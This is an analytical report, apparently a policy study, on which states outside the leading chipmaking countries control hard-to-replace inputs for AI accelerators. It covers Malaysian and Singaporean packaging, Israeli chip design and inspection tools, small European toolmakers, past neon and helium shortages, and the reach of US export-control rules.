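Most of the figures for plants outside Malaysia and Singapore come from Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026). Based on these figures, a new site appears to take two to five years. Micron's two years is near the fast end, helped by a location beside its existing factories and a government that wanted the plant. SK hynix delayed its US start date by a year. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC's own US packaging plant is due by 2029.

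Owners can cancel a future plant much faster than they can replace a working one. In 2025 Intel dropped a planned €4.6 billion assembly and test plant in Poland and a much larger fab complex in Germany, as James (2026) recalls in *Intel's big $5 billion bet on Ireland aims to right the wrongs*. That year Intel also decided to move its assembly and test work from Costa Rica to Vietnam and Malaysia. Penang gained from the move, but the same cost-cutting, in which Malaysia had no vote, briefly put Penang's new Intel complex in doubt, according to CRN Asia's *Intel's Malaysian packaging complex set for first-phase operations this year* (2026).

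Sunk costs make owners somewhat less likely to leave. Micron has invested more than S$40 billion in Singapore since 1998, and Intel's contractors have built the buildings in Penang, at a cost of RM12 billion according to InvestPenang's *Intel CEO’s Meeting with Penang Chief Minister*. A company will tolerate a lot of official delay before it writes off that much. But a government that held up exports to win a political argument would lose the next plant and probably the one after it.

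Some owners come from countries unlikely to join the coalition. China's Tongfu Microelectronics owns 85 percent of a plant in Penang that packages processors for AMD, which kept the other 15 percent. American pressure on AMD could reduce the plant's orders, but Malaysian law could more directly control its other work.

The United States could apply its own law to Intel and Micron whether or not Malaysia and Singapore joined a coalition. Singapore and four other American partners signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in December 2025, according to Heidlage and Kolluru's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*. Malaysia did not sign it.

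### Restricted chips that pass through

Malaysia and Singapore also matter because finished accelerators pass through them. For example, TSMC may package a chip in Taiwan, where a contractor mounts it in a server. A trading company in Singapore may then buy the server and send it to a data centre in Malaysia. Sending the server on to China may break American export controls, even though no Malaysian or Singaporean plant helped make it.

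Fewer chips pass through Singapore than sales figures suggest. Nvidia billed customers there for 18 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025, but shipped less than 2 percent of its products to the country by value. The two figures differ because many multinational companies pay their invoices from Singapore.

Singapore's prosecutors say some of the diversion is real. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would end up with servers worth about $390 million. Singapore's law minister said Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, and that the machines had then gone to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. Investigators still had to establish whether Malaysia was the final destination.

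The prosecutors used fraud law because Singapore does not consider itself bound to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. This limits how much such cases can help a coalition, because fraud requires a deceived supplier. A seller who knew where the servers were going would have to be caught some other way.

Malaysia's written rules go further. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry began to require a permit for exporting American high-performance AI chips or moving them through the country. Exporters must give at least 30 days' notice. The rule relies on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which lets officials control goods outside the country's standing control list if they suspect misuse. The rule's effect depends on inspections, since a smuggler can describe a server as ordinary computer equipment.

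A permit requirement for moving chips also does not stop buyers from using them where they are. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on rented servers there, without the chips leaving the country.

Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, signed in October 2025, would go beyond the permit rule. It would commit Malaysia to align its controls on sensitive technology with American ones and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. But the agreement could take effect only after both governments completed their domestic procedures. They had not done so by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to soften. The ruling removed much of what Malaysia stood to gain, so a coalition would be unwise to rely on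 the export-control terms.

The permit rule is based on a Malaysian statute, so it does not depend on the agreement. Malaysia could repeal the rule but has a strong reason to keep it, because its data centres need AI chips and American officials were considering limits on sales of those chips to Malaysia when the rule came in. A coalition that controls the supply of accelerators could threaten the same limits to get Malaysian customs officers to cooperate without giving Malaysia a vote. Carrying out the threat would be expensive for the American cloud companies that have built data centres there.

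## Chip design teams and inspection equipment in Israel

Foreign chip companies own plants in Malaysia and Singapore, but in Israel they mostly employ engineers to design chips, which TSMC then makes in Taiwan. If those engineers stopped work, current chips would stay in production but future ones would be delayed. Israel also makes machines that measure and inspect wafers, and two of the leading makers are Israeli companies.

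### Nvidia's networking chips

Nvidia's operations in Israel are its largest outside the United States. They grew out of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking chips that Nvidia agreed to buy in 2019 for about $7 billion. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had about 6,200 employees in Israel, up from more than 3,000 in late 2023. They work in research, operations, sales and marketing.

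The chips they design carry data over three distances:

- **Within a rack:** NVLink connects GPUs so closely that they can share work almost like one large chip.
- **Between racks:** InfiniBand or Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet, connects thousands of servers through network cards and switches.
- **Between data centres:** Nvidia's Israeli engineers have developed a way for distant sites to operate as if they were in one place, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper.

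In May 2026 Calcalist wrote that InfiniBand, NVLink and Spectrum-X are largely developed in Israel. The claim about NVLink can only be true of later versions, because Nvidia introduced NVLink in 2016, before it owned Mellanox.

Accounts also differ on Rubin, the six-chip platform that Nvidia (2026) announced in January 2026. Globes' *Nvidia CEO presents almost all-Israeli supercomputer* credits Israel with every chip except the GPU, which means the central processor, Vera, and the four communications chips. Calcalist's *Nvidia leans on Israeli R&D in new Rubin AI platform* says only that several of the chips were developed in Israel or with significant help from Israeli teams. Calcalist's version is more likely to be right, since large companies usually spread the work on one chip over several countries.

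### Why links limit the size of a training cluster

When many accelerators train one model, each works through its own share of the data, and then they all combine their results before starting the next step. An accelerator that is waiting for results does no useful work. If a step would take one accelerator W seconds, N accelerators share it evenly, and the exchange of results takes c seconds, then

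time per step = W/N + c

Adding accelerators shrinks only the first term, so a step can never take less than c seconds. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what share of their time accelerators would spend computing if W were 100,000 seconds.

| Accelerators | Exchange takes 2 seconds | Exchange takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83% | 91% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 50% |

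With 100,000 accelerators, halving the exchange time cuts each step from three seconds to two, so the same cluster does 50% more work in the same time. Real clusters do better than those in the table because they exchange some results while computing. Developers can also give each accelerator more data per step, though beyond a point this adds little to what the model learns.

Gilad Shainer, who oversees Nvidia's networking products, says in Globes' *Nvidia's advantage is in connectivity born in Israel* that the company used to focus on a single processor and now designs the whole data centre as one unit. This makes Nvidia's links harder to replace within a rack than between racks. Nvidia's GPUs are designed to use NVLink within a rack, and Nvidia supplies the switches. Between racks, a buyer can use Ethernet switches built around chips from Broadcom, an American rival.

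### Amazon, Intel, Google and Apple

Amazon bought the Israeli start-up Annapurna Labs in 2015 for $350 million. Goldman (2025) reports in *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* that Annapurna's first Graviton server processor came out in 2018, followed by two kinds of AI accelerator, Inferentia in 2019 and Trainium in 2020. The AI company Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon plans to start selling the current version, Trainium3, to outside customers in 2027.

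Annapurna began in Israel, but much of its accelerator work takes place in Texas. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's secretive AI weapon* (2024) reported that the largest lab was in Tel Aviv and that engineers in Israel did most of Graviton's hardware design, while the hardware and software engineers for Trainium and Inferentia worked in Austin. Trainium still depends partly on Israel. Amazon's *Chip Design Engineer*, a job notice for Tel Aviv or Haifa, describes work on the circuits that connect a chip to networks, storage and other chips, and states that all Annapurna's products will use them. Calcalist (2025) reported that Amazon's Haifa centre employed hundreds of people in January 2025.

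Three other American companies design chips in Israel:

- **Intel** had about 9,000 employees there in early 2025, including those at its fab in Kiryat Gat. Its Haifa engineers have designed many of its PC processors. In 2019 it bought Habana Labs, whose Gaudi accelerators reached a third generation in 2024 but sold poorly.
- **Google** hired Uri Frank from Intel in 2021 to build a server-chip team in Israel, which contributed to its Axion processor.
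- **Apple** designs parts of its phone and computer processors there. The Information reported in December 2024 that the Israeli team was also leading work on Apple's first AI server chip.

Losing access to Israel would affect Nvidia's networking and Amazon's processors most. It would affect Google's accelerators less, since Google designs them mainly in the United States.

### Inspection and measurement equipment

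Fabs check wafers between steps because an advanced wafer takes about three months to make. Without these checks, if a fab started 1,000 wafers a day and a machine used for the first layer drifted out of adjustment, some 90,000 flawed wafers would be in progress by the time the first one was finished. Measurement tools show whether features have the right size and position, while inspection tools detect particles, scratches and broken patterns.

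Many chip features are too small to see with ordinary light, so tools such as those from the Israeli company Nova measure them indirectly. They shine light on a repeating pattern and record how strongly each wavelength reflects. Software then compares these measurements with the reflections calculated for many possible shapes, and the closest match gives the width and depth of the features.

| Maker | Owner | Israeli site | What its Israeli tools check | Rivals |
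|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova | Israeli | Rehovot | Film thickness and the shape of features | KLA and Onto (United States) |
| Camtek | Israeli | Migdal HaEmek | Solder bumps and surface defects in packaging | Onto, KLA |
| KLA | American | Migdal HaEmek | Whether each layer lines up with the one below | ASML |
| Applied Materials | American | Rehovot | Feature widths and defects, using electron beams | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), KLA, ASML |

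Camtek's tools matter most for AI chips. In an HBM stack or an advanced package, a single solder bump that is too short leaves a connection open. About half of Camtek's sales come from packaging for high-performance computing.

KLA has more than half of the world market for this kind of equipment, and earned about ten times as much as Nova and Camtek together in 2024. ASML names KLA and Applied Materials as competitors in tools that support complex patterning. About two-fifths of the 535 systems ASML sold in 2025 were not lithography machines, and were presumably for measurement and inspection.

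A coalition of the leading six could therefore replace Nova and Camtek with suppliers in its members' territory, after chipmakers spent some months approving the new tools. KLA's and Applied Materials' Israeli products would be harder to replace, because those companies would have to move production. To deny inspection tools to China, a coalition would also need Israel's two independent makers, Nova and Camtek, to stop selling there. Both have large sales in China, but some of their tools contain American parts, which gives the United States leverage over them too.

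### What the Israeli government could withhold

Israel's export control lists cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Officials could require a licence before an engineer near Haifa sends certain design files to California. This would disrupt work quickly, because the Israeli and American teams collaborate every day. Amazon's Austin lab, for example, has network connections that let engineers in Israel and Canada test chips remotely. But the American parent company owns the designs and would keep every file it had already received.

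The government has more say over technology it has helped to pay for. A company that accepts a grant from the Israel Innovation Authority, a state agency, needs approval to move the resulting know-how abroad and may have to repay up to six times the grant. For a $10 million grant, that is at most about $60 million plus interest, a small sum for a company like Nvidia, which made a profit of almost $60 billion in the three months to July 2026. Moving technology abroad can also lead to a large tax bill. After Microsoft bought the software company Gteko and took over its technology and staff, an Israeli court ruled in 2017 that Gteko should be taxed almost as if it had sold its entire business.

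Israel could also keep control by blocking foreign purchases, but it is too late to do that for Mellanox and Annapurna, and Israel has no general law like Britain's for screening purchases of technology companies. China has so far had more influence over Israeli chip mergers than Israel has. It approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, and in September 2025 its regulator accused Nvidia of breaking Chinese competition law after the deal. Intel abandoned its purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker, in 2023 because China had not approved it.

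Using any of these powers against Nvidia would be expensive for Israel. In October 2026 the Bank of Israel forecast growth of 5.6 percent for the year, or 3.4 percent without the effect of advanced technology sales led by Nvidia, according to The Times of Israel's *Jensen Huang's dramatic exit clouds Nvidia's plans to expand its Israel footprint*. Israel also wants AI chips of its own. Nvidia and four partners plan to build about $20 billion of data centres there, with more than 200,000 GPUs by 2030, according to NEWSru.co.il's *"Калькалист": Nvidia намерена удвоить свой штат в Израиле* (2026). Israel belongs to Pax Silica, but in January 2025 the United States had placed it in the middle tier of a short-lived licensing scheme for AI chips, so it has reason not to take its supply of them for granted.

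### How chip work has fared during the wars

The wars since October 2023 have tested how well these teams work when many people are absent. Israel called up about 360,000 reservists in the first weeks, including roughly 10 to 15 percent of technology workers. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that the army had called up a substantial number of its Israeli employees, which might disrupt product development. One Nvidia engineer, Avinatan Or, was a hostage in Gaza for two years.

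No major chip company has publicly blamed the wars for a serious delay to an AI chip. In August 2026 Nvidia said the conflict had not significantly affected its supply chain for networking products, including its Israeli operations, but that escalation could still affect future products. A design flaw caused the best-known delay of the period, to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in 2024. Intel paused a $25 billion expansion at Kiryat Gat in June 2024, but it was short of money and soon cut back in Europe too.

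Equipment makers also kept working. In June 2025 Iranian missiles hit the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, the city where Nova and Applied Materials have sites, and Israel closed its airspace for days. Nova and Camtek reported record sales for that quarter. ASML says regional tensions have had limited impact on it, but only a limited portion of its suppliers, customers and support teams are in Israel, so its experience is weak evidence about companies with thousands of engineers there.

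Company statements could also miss small delays. If 15 percent of a team is away for four months, the team loses the equivalent of 0.6 months of full-team work, or about 18 days. Over a project of two or three years, colleagues could make up much of that by working longer hours. The delay could be far longer if the only person who understood a particular circuit was away. The wars show that the teams can cope with partial absences, but nobody has tested what happens when a whole design centre stops for a year.

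### Could the teams move?

The Israel Innovation Authority estimated that about 8,300 technology workers, roughly 2 percent of the sector's workforce, left the country for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024. An American company could offer its Israeli staff visas and jobs abroad, but family ties or military duties would keep many of them in Israel. The government could also restrict travel during a crisis.

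Amazon's Austin lab is better evidence that a company can build up the necessary experience elsewhere. Rami Sinno, who came from Arm, helped recruit a team in Austin that designed Amazon's accelerators from scratch. Amazon had its first AI chip on the market within about four years of buying Annapurna. However, the Austin team could draw on Annapurna's existing engineers in Israel, and a company cut off from Israel would lose that help.

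One reason given for why the experience cannot move is that chips take a long time to develop. Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna, told Goldman that a new AI chip takes 18 to 36 months to deliver. Gil Luria, an investment analyst, estimated that if Annapurna had started its AI work five years later, it would still have been years away from a finished product. Tal Aspir, of the consulting firm BDO, calls Nvidia's Israeli centres the "irreplaceable engineering backbone" of its networking, but does not estimate how long it would take to replace them.

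Companies' spending suggests that they find it easier to go where the engineers are. Nvidia nearly doubled its Israeli staff during the wars. Calcalist's *After raising $110M, NeuroBlade's engineers join Amazon's Annapurna Labs in quiet exit* reports that Amazon hired dozens of engineers as a team from NeuroBlade, an Israeli start-up, in October 2025. Nvidia also plans a campus for about 10,000 people in Kiryat Tivon, near Haifa, with construction from 2027 to 2031. The plan came into doubt when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, but less than three weeks later a vice-president said the company still intended to double its staff in Israel. Some of the new jobs will be outside chip design, since current advertisements include data-centre engineers and a property purchasing manager.

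A company that lost all its Israeli engineers would probably need three to five years to hire a new team and deliver its first competitive chip. In the meantime, it could sell existing designs, and its customers could turn to Broadcom for links between racks. AI may shorten the wait. Bshara said in December 2026 that Amazon's engineers had reached a "dead end" and that Annapurna's team then used AI coding agents to create two new management tools, which significantly improved a chip's performance (גלעד, 2026, *הישראלי הבכיר באמזון על הקושי להתחרות באנבידיה*). Experienced chip engineers directed those agents, so the example does not show that a new team could do the same.

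## Other small suppliers and past interruptions

Besides Germany, the UK, Malaysia, Singapore and Israel, at least five other states outside the leading six, all in Europe, arguably have a hold on a narrow part of chipmaking.

| State | Firm and product | Share | Main rivals | Do AI accelerators need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | EV Group, wafer bonders | 83% | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), 13% | Yes, mainly for HBM |
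| Austria | IMS, multi-beam mask writers | Most of the market | NuFlare (Japan) | Yes, for EUV masks |
| Sweden | Mycronic, laser mask writers | 97% | Makers of electron-beam writers | Only for the less demanding masks |
| Switzerland | VAT, vacuum valves | About 75% | American, Japanese and South Korean firms | Yes, inside the fab's machines |
| France | Soitec, silicon-on-insulator wafers | Most of the market | Shin-Etsu (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan) | No, but some optical links between servers do |
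| Belgium | imec, research on new processes | Not measurable | Research centres in France and the United States | Only future ones |

The shares for EV Group, SUSS MicroTec and Mycronic come from Lin and date from about 2021. The Swiss figure is VAT's own estimate.

Memory makers need bonders because they grind HBM wafers thinner than a human hair before stacking the dies. Wafers that thin bend and break, so a bonder glues each one to a stiff carrier before grinding, and another machine separates them afterward. Early American export controls did not focus on these tools, and Lin suggests that policymakers look at them again.

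IMS, a company near Vienna that is majority-owned by Intel, makes machines that draw photomasks with about 262,000 electron beams at once. Older machines draw one shape at a time with a single beam, so a complicated EUV mask can take them days. But the industry needs few of the IMS machines. If a mask takes ten hours and a processor needs 25 EUV masks, one machine working 80 percent of the time can draw the EUV masks for 28 designs a year. Chipmakers then use each set to print thousands of wafers.

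Mycronic's lasers draw coarser patterns. Lin's data list them as maskless tools because the laser works without a mask, but they mostly produce masks for displays and for the simpler layers of chips. Electron-beam writers can also draw these masks, at a higher cost.

Many of the fab's machines use VAT's valves. Etching and deposition take place in a vacuum, and a valve has to open for every wafer without letting in air or shedding particles. Soitec's wafers have a thin film of silicon on an insulating layer, which suits phone radios and chips that turn electrical signals into light, but accelerator processors use ordinary wafers. Chipmakers and toolmakers test processes at imec years before they use them, so every current accelerator could stay in production if imec closed tomorrow.

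The list gets much longer if it includes the parts inside chipmaking machines. If only 1 percent of the 5,100 suppliers in ASML's *2025 Annual Report* were as hard to replace as Zeiss, there would be 51 such suppliers. Including materials would add Qatar, Algeria and Ukraine, none of which makes advanced chips.

Three interruptions since 2021 give better evidence than market shares of which suppliers matter.

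### Malaysian packaging plants in 2021

In June 2021 Malaysia closed most workplaces to slow the spread of Covid-19. Electronics plants could stay open with 60 percent of their staff, but outbreaks shut some completely for days or weeks. The government began lifting the limits for vaccinated workforces in mid-August. If output fell in proportion to staffing, the world lost about 5 percent of its outsourced assembly and test capacity (40 percent of Malaysia's 13 percent share).

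Some carmakers lost far more than 5 percent of their output. Toyota cut its planned worldwide production for September by 40 percent, or about 360,000 vehicles, mainly because of infections at suppliers in Southeast Asia. Nissan closed its large Tennessee plant for two weeks, and Ford stopped building its best-selling pickup at one factory for a week. Chinese carmakers ran short of Bosch's stability-control units because STMicroelectronics packaged the units' chips at a plant in Muar, in southern Malaysia. A carmaker cannot deliver a car without these brake controls, and apparently no other plant could quickly take over the packaging.

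In May 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners predicted that chip shortages would reduce that year's car production by 3.9 million vehicles. By September it had raised its estimate to 7.7 million. The disruption in Malaysia accounts for only part of the increase. Its effects on production and prices are hard to isolate because chips were already scarce and getting more expensive. Carmakers left out features such as heated seats and parked unfinished vehicles while they waited for chips.

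Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, blames the carmakers' supply chain managers, calling their performance "Little League level". He has a point, since many carmakers had cancelled chip orders in 2020 and kept few chips in stock. But better managers could not have got a second plant approved in a few weeks.

### Ukrainian neon in 2022

Neon is most of the gas in the lasers of DUV machines, which print most layers even on an advanced chip. EUV machines need no neon. Before Russia's invasion in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, purified roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped when the war began. Ingas was in Mariupol, which Russia captured, so buyers had to treat its output as permanently lost.

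One producer said prices had risen by as much as 500 percent between December 2021 and the invasion. Analysts warned that new neon plants would take nine months to two years to build, while many chipmakers had only weeks or a few months of stock.

Yet no major chipmaker reported losing output for lack of neon. The industry had been through a smaller scare in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and neon prices also jumped. Afterwards, laser makers found ways to use less of the gas and chipmakers signed up other suppliers. In 2022 Chinese producers expanded, and the South Korean steelmaker POSCO began extracting neon from air at its own works. By October SK hynix was getting 40 percent of its neon from South Korea. Buyers were also lucky that demand for memory chips fell in the second half of the year.

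### Gulf helium in 2026

Fabs blow helium across the back of a wafer during etching to carry heat away evenly. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar extracts it at Ras Laffan, the world's largest plant for liquefied natural gas (LNG). Chan (2026) reported in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* that the state gas company halted production there on 2 March 2026 after Iranian drone attacks. More strikes later that month did damage that the company expected to take years to repair, and that would cut its yearly helium exports by 14 percent. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its helium.

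The interruption was still going on eight months later. In late June Qatar was preparing to resume LNG shipments, but an attack on one of its tankers on 7 July set this back. The next Qatari LNG cargo did not go through the strait until the end of the month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). Gnana (2026), in *Qatar LNG won’t return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say*, reported that about 17 percent of the country's LNG capacity was out of action in September. St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, described helium exports as still severely curtailed in late October. On 6 November Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the loss of helium at about 30 percent of world supply. That is Qatar's entire normal share, so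 the true figure may be a little lower if some helium left on the few ships that sailed.

Other governments made the shortage worse. Russia restricted its helium exports in April to protect its own users, and China imposed a temporary export ban on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, read the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long shortage.

Chipmakers in East Asia looked badly exposed. South Korea bought about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, which include helium, in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that fabs would be affected within weeks. The experts Chan interviewed also expected shortages within weeks, but thought a full-blown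 crisis unlikely because gas suppliers would put chipmakers and hospitals first.

Chan's experts were closer to the truth. Hutcheson's *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. In June TSMC still expected no significant impact, and Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none. In November a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had not heard of any plant closing. The clearest sign of strain was that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, had begun rationing.

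Spot prices for helium doubled within three weeks, but only about 2 percent of helium normally sells on the spot market. Contract prices rose less. The gas company Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices in Japan by over 30 percent from July (Chiang 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

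Chipmakers escaped mainly because they use only about a quarter of the world's helium. Edison's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* put world supply at about 184 million cubic metres a year at the start of 2026, and demand at about 170 million. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) reports that Qatar produced 63 million in 2025. Without Qatar, other producers could still supply 121 million, or 71 percent of demand, and chipmakers needed only about 43 million. *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) quotes a Moody's analyst who says chip companies can outbid nearly all other users. Much of the shortage must therefore have fallen on buyers with less money or lower priority, such as laboratories and balloon sellers.

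Stored helium covered some of the rest. The gas company Linde opened an underground salt cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet, or about 85 million cubic metres. The worldwide shortfall was about 4 million cubic metres a month, so a full cavern could have covered it for about 20 months. Linde has not said how full it was. The US government had finished selling its helium reserve in 2024, so the stocks that helped were private.

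Chipmakers also took steps of their own:

- **Stocks:** Samsung and SK hynix reportedly held four to six months' worth, according to Firstpost. Liquid helium lasts only 35 to 48 days in a shipping container before it starts to escape, so they presumably kept much of this as compressed gas or left it with their suppliers.
- **Recycling:** TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. A fab that recovers 90 percent has to buy half as much as one that recovers 80 percent.
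- **New suppliers:** By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, reported.

The lasting damage at Ras Laffan looks manageable. A 14 percent cut in Qatar's output would remove about 9 million cubic metres a year, less than the 14 million surplus the market had at the start of 2026.

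Hutcheson had predicted in March that the helium shortage would be a "nothing burger" for chip sales. He based this on nine earlier disasters, one of which disabled half the world's capacity for a packaging material (presumably the 1993 explosion at Sumitomo Chemical's resin plant in Japan). On average, chip sales in the year after each disaster were slightly above their five-year trend. He was right about helium, but total sales are a poor measure of harm to particular buyers. Worldwide chip sales grew by about a quarter in 2021, even though chip shortages kept carmakers from building millions of vehicles that year.

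### What these cases can show about EUV optics

Nobody has had to cope with a long stoppage at Zeiss. The closest comparison is a fire in January 2022 at ASML's own factory in Berlin. It damaged an area where workers made wafer clamps, a part of EUV machines, and ASML found ways to avoid a significant loss of output that year. But the fire affected only about 200 square metres of a much larger site, so ASML still had its staff, designs and most of its equipment.

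| | Malaysian packaging | Ukrainian neon | Qatari helium | German EUV optics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world supply | 13% | About half | About a third | All |
| Length of interruption | About 2½ months of limits | Permanent for one of two producers | Over 8 months | None so far |
| Price change | Not separable from the wider shortage | Up to 500%, mostly before the invasion | Spot price doubled; over 30% on Japanese contracts | No open market |
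| Output lost | Part of 7.7 million cars | No major chipmaker reported any | No major chipmaker reported any | Unknown |
| Who could fill the gap | Other plants, after approval | Chinese and South Korean producers | American producers and storage | Nobody at present |

Past interruptions in the supply of the two gases are a poor guide to what would happen if the supply of EUV optics were interrupted. No other gas can replace helium at a reasonable price, but American helium is identical to Qatari helium, and a fab can use it as soon as it arrives. Only Zeiss makes EUV mirrors. Chipmakers could also get gas by outbidding other users, but ASML is the only buyer of Zeiss's EUV optics and would have nobody to outbid. Recycling wouldn't solve the problem either, because each new machine needs a complete set of mirrors.

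Malaysia is the better comparison because a small loss of world capacity there did great damage to buyers who needed a particular part from a particular plant, and the same would be true of ASML. However, a mirror would take years to replace, rather than the weeks or months it took to replace a packaged chip.

A stoppage at Zeiss, however, would do harm more slowly than a loss of gas, because it would mainly keep fabs from expanding. If it lasted as long as the helium interruption, it would delay roughly 57 of the 85 or so EUV machines that ASML plans for 2027, but the machines already in fabs would keep working. Past interruptions therefore suggest that a coalition could withstand a few months without German optics, but they give no reason to think it could withstand several years.

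### Where the list should stop

A useful cut-off would keep Germany on the list and leave out Qatar and Ukraine, whose gases chipmakers managed to replace. The six tests of what makes an input hard to replace can be cut down to three conditions, all of which a state has to meet:

1. Companies use the state's input to make today's AI accelerators or the servers around them, even if only inside a fab's machines.
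2. The replacement time is longer than a year, after counting what existing rivals could add.
3. The state's government could stop most of the supply.

The rule leaves out stockpiles because they affect how soon a stoppage does harm, not how hard the input is to replace. Qatar fails the second condition because East Asian buyers switched to American helium within about four months.

Austria narrowly passes. HBM makers need bonders, and mask makers need IMS's writers. On Lin's figures, SUSS MicroTec would have to grow to more than seven times its size to serve both its own customers and EV Group's (96/13). That probably exaggerates the problem, because the market shares are old and cover bonders of every kind, and Tokyo Electron in Japan also makes some. NuFlare could also sell more mask writers. But building and approving that much precision equipment within a year would be very difficult.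 Both Austrian firms manufacture in Austria, which could refuse them licences to export outside the EU, whoever owns them.

Switzerland narrowly misses the list of chokepoint states. Chipmaking machines need vacuum valves, and the Swiss company VAT has about three quarters of the market. Its rivals could hardly quadruple their output in a year to replace it, and toolmakers would have to test every new valve for leaks and particles. But VAT also has a large factory in Penang, Malaysia, which the Swiss government cannot close. If that factory turned out to depend on Swiss parts, Switzerland would belong on the list.

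The other three European states are clearer cases. Sweden fails the second condition because electron-beam tools can draw the same masks. France and Belgium fail the first, though France could qualify if optical links become standard in AI servers.

The one-year limit also puts Malaysia's place on the list in doubt. Other plants could take over its ordinary assembly work within months, so its place depends on the advanced packaging that Intel is bringing to Penang. The limit is a judgement, based on how long chipmakers have managed without Qatar's helium and on Nvidia's roughly yearly release of new accelerator generations. A three-month limit would put Malaysia back on the list, and a three-year limit would probably remove Austria.

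## Controlling foreign suppliers without their governments

A coalition can stop a company from selling to outsiders by persuading the company's government to forbid it. The United States also claims the right to forbid such sales itself, even when the company, its factory and the buyer are all abroad. If these American bans worked on every supplier in Germany, Israel and Singapore, a coalition led by the United States could deny chipmaking equipment to China without giving those states a vote.

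American law applies to foreign goods in two ways. A foreign direct product rule covers a product because of how a company made it, and the rule on minimum US content covers a product because of what it contains.

### How the rules apply to a German part

Suppose a German company makes a control unit for wafer inspection machines, and a Chinese fab orders one as a spare part. The unit has never been in the United States. In December 2024 the American export control agency issued two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). To find out whether it needs an American licence under them, the German company has to answer five questions:

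1. **Is the product on the list?** The rules cover certain chipmaking machines and some parts specially designed for them.
2. **Does it have a link to American technology?** Any of three links is enough. The unit may be a direct product of controlled American know-how or software. A major machine in the company's factory may itself be a product of American technology. Or the unit may contain something, such as a chip, that came from a factory with such a machine.
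3. **Where is it going?** One rule covers the more advanced equipment when it goes to China or another country under an American arms embargo. The other covers a longer list of equipment, but only if the deal involves a company that the Bureau has blacklisted for its role in advanced chipmaking.
4. **Does the seller know the destination or buyer?** Having reason to know counts as knowing, so the company gains nothing by not asking.
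5. **Is the seller in an exempt country?** Germany is exempt, so a German company shipping from Germany needs no American licence under either rule. It may still need a German one.

If the same company shipped the unit from a plant in Malaysia, it might have to apply to Washington for a license. The Bureau reviews some applications case by case, for example when the buyer could get an uncontrolled foreign product that does the same job.

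The second question gives the rules their reach. The Bureau found American tools so common in chip factories that it tells exporters to presume any chip was made with them. Assembly, testing and packaging count as part of making a chip, so a chip tested on a single American machine can count as made with American tools. To disprove the presumption, an exporter would have to trace each chip in the product back to the equipment that made it.

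The rule on minimum US content uses a simple ratio:

US share = value of controlled US parts / value of the finished product

American controls apply to most foreign-made goods going to China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the goods' value. In a $2 million machine with $200,000 of these parts, the share is 10 percent, so the controls would not normally apply. The December 2024 rule removed the threshold for listed chipmaking equipment that contains an American chip. A $100 chip, 0.005 percent of the same machine's value, is now enough to bring the machine under the controls unless one of the exemptions applies.

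### Which countries are exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which make most of the non-American equipment, as well as Germany, the UK and Austria. Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are not exempt.

The Bureau explains that governments on the list belong to international export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the legal power to control the equipment themselves. This is consistent with the absence of Israel, Malaysia and Singapore, which are outside Wassenaar. It does not explain the absence of South Korea, which is a member, although South Korean exporters face a milder version of the rule on blacklisted buyers. For the more advanced equipment, any country can exempt its exporters from the American licence requirement by adopting equivalent controls.

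Whether a supplier needs an American licence also depends on its nationality. For sales from Singapore to a blacklisted Chinese buyer, the local toolmaker ASMPT needs one for a much longer list of equipment than a Dutch or Swiss company with a plant there does.

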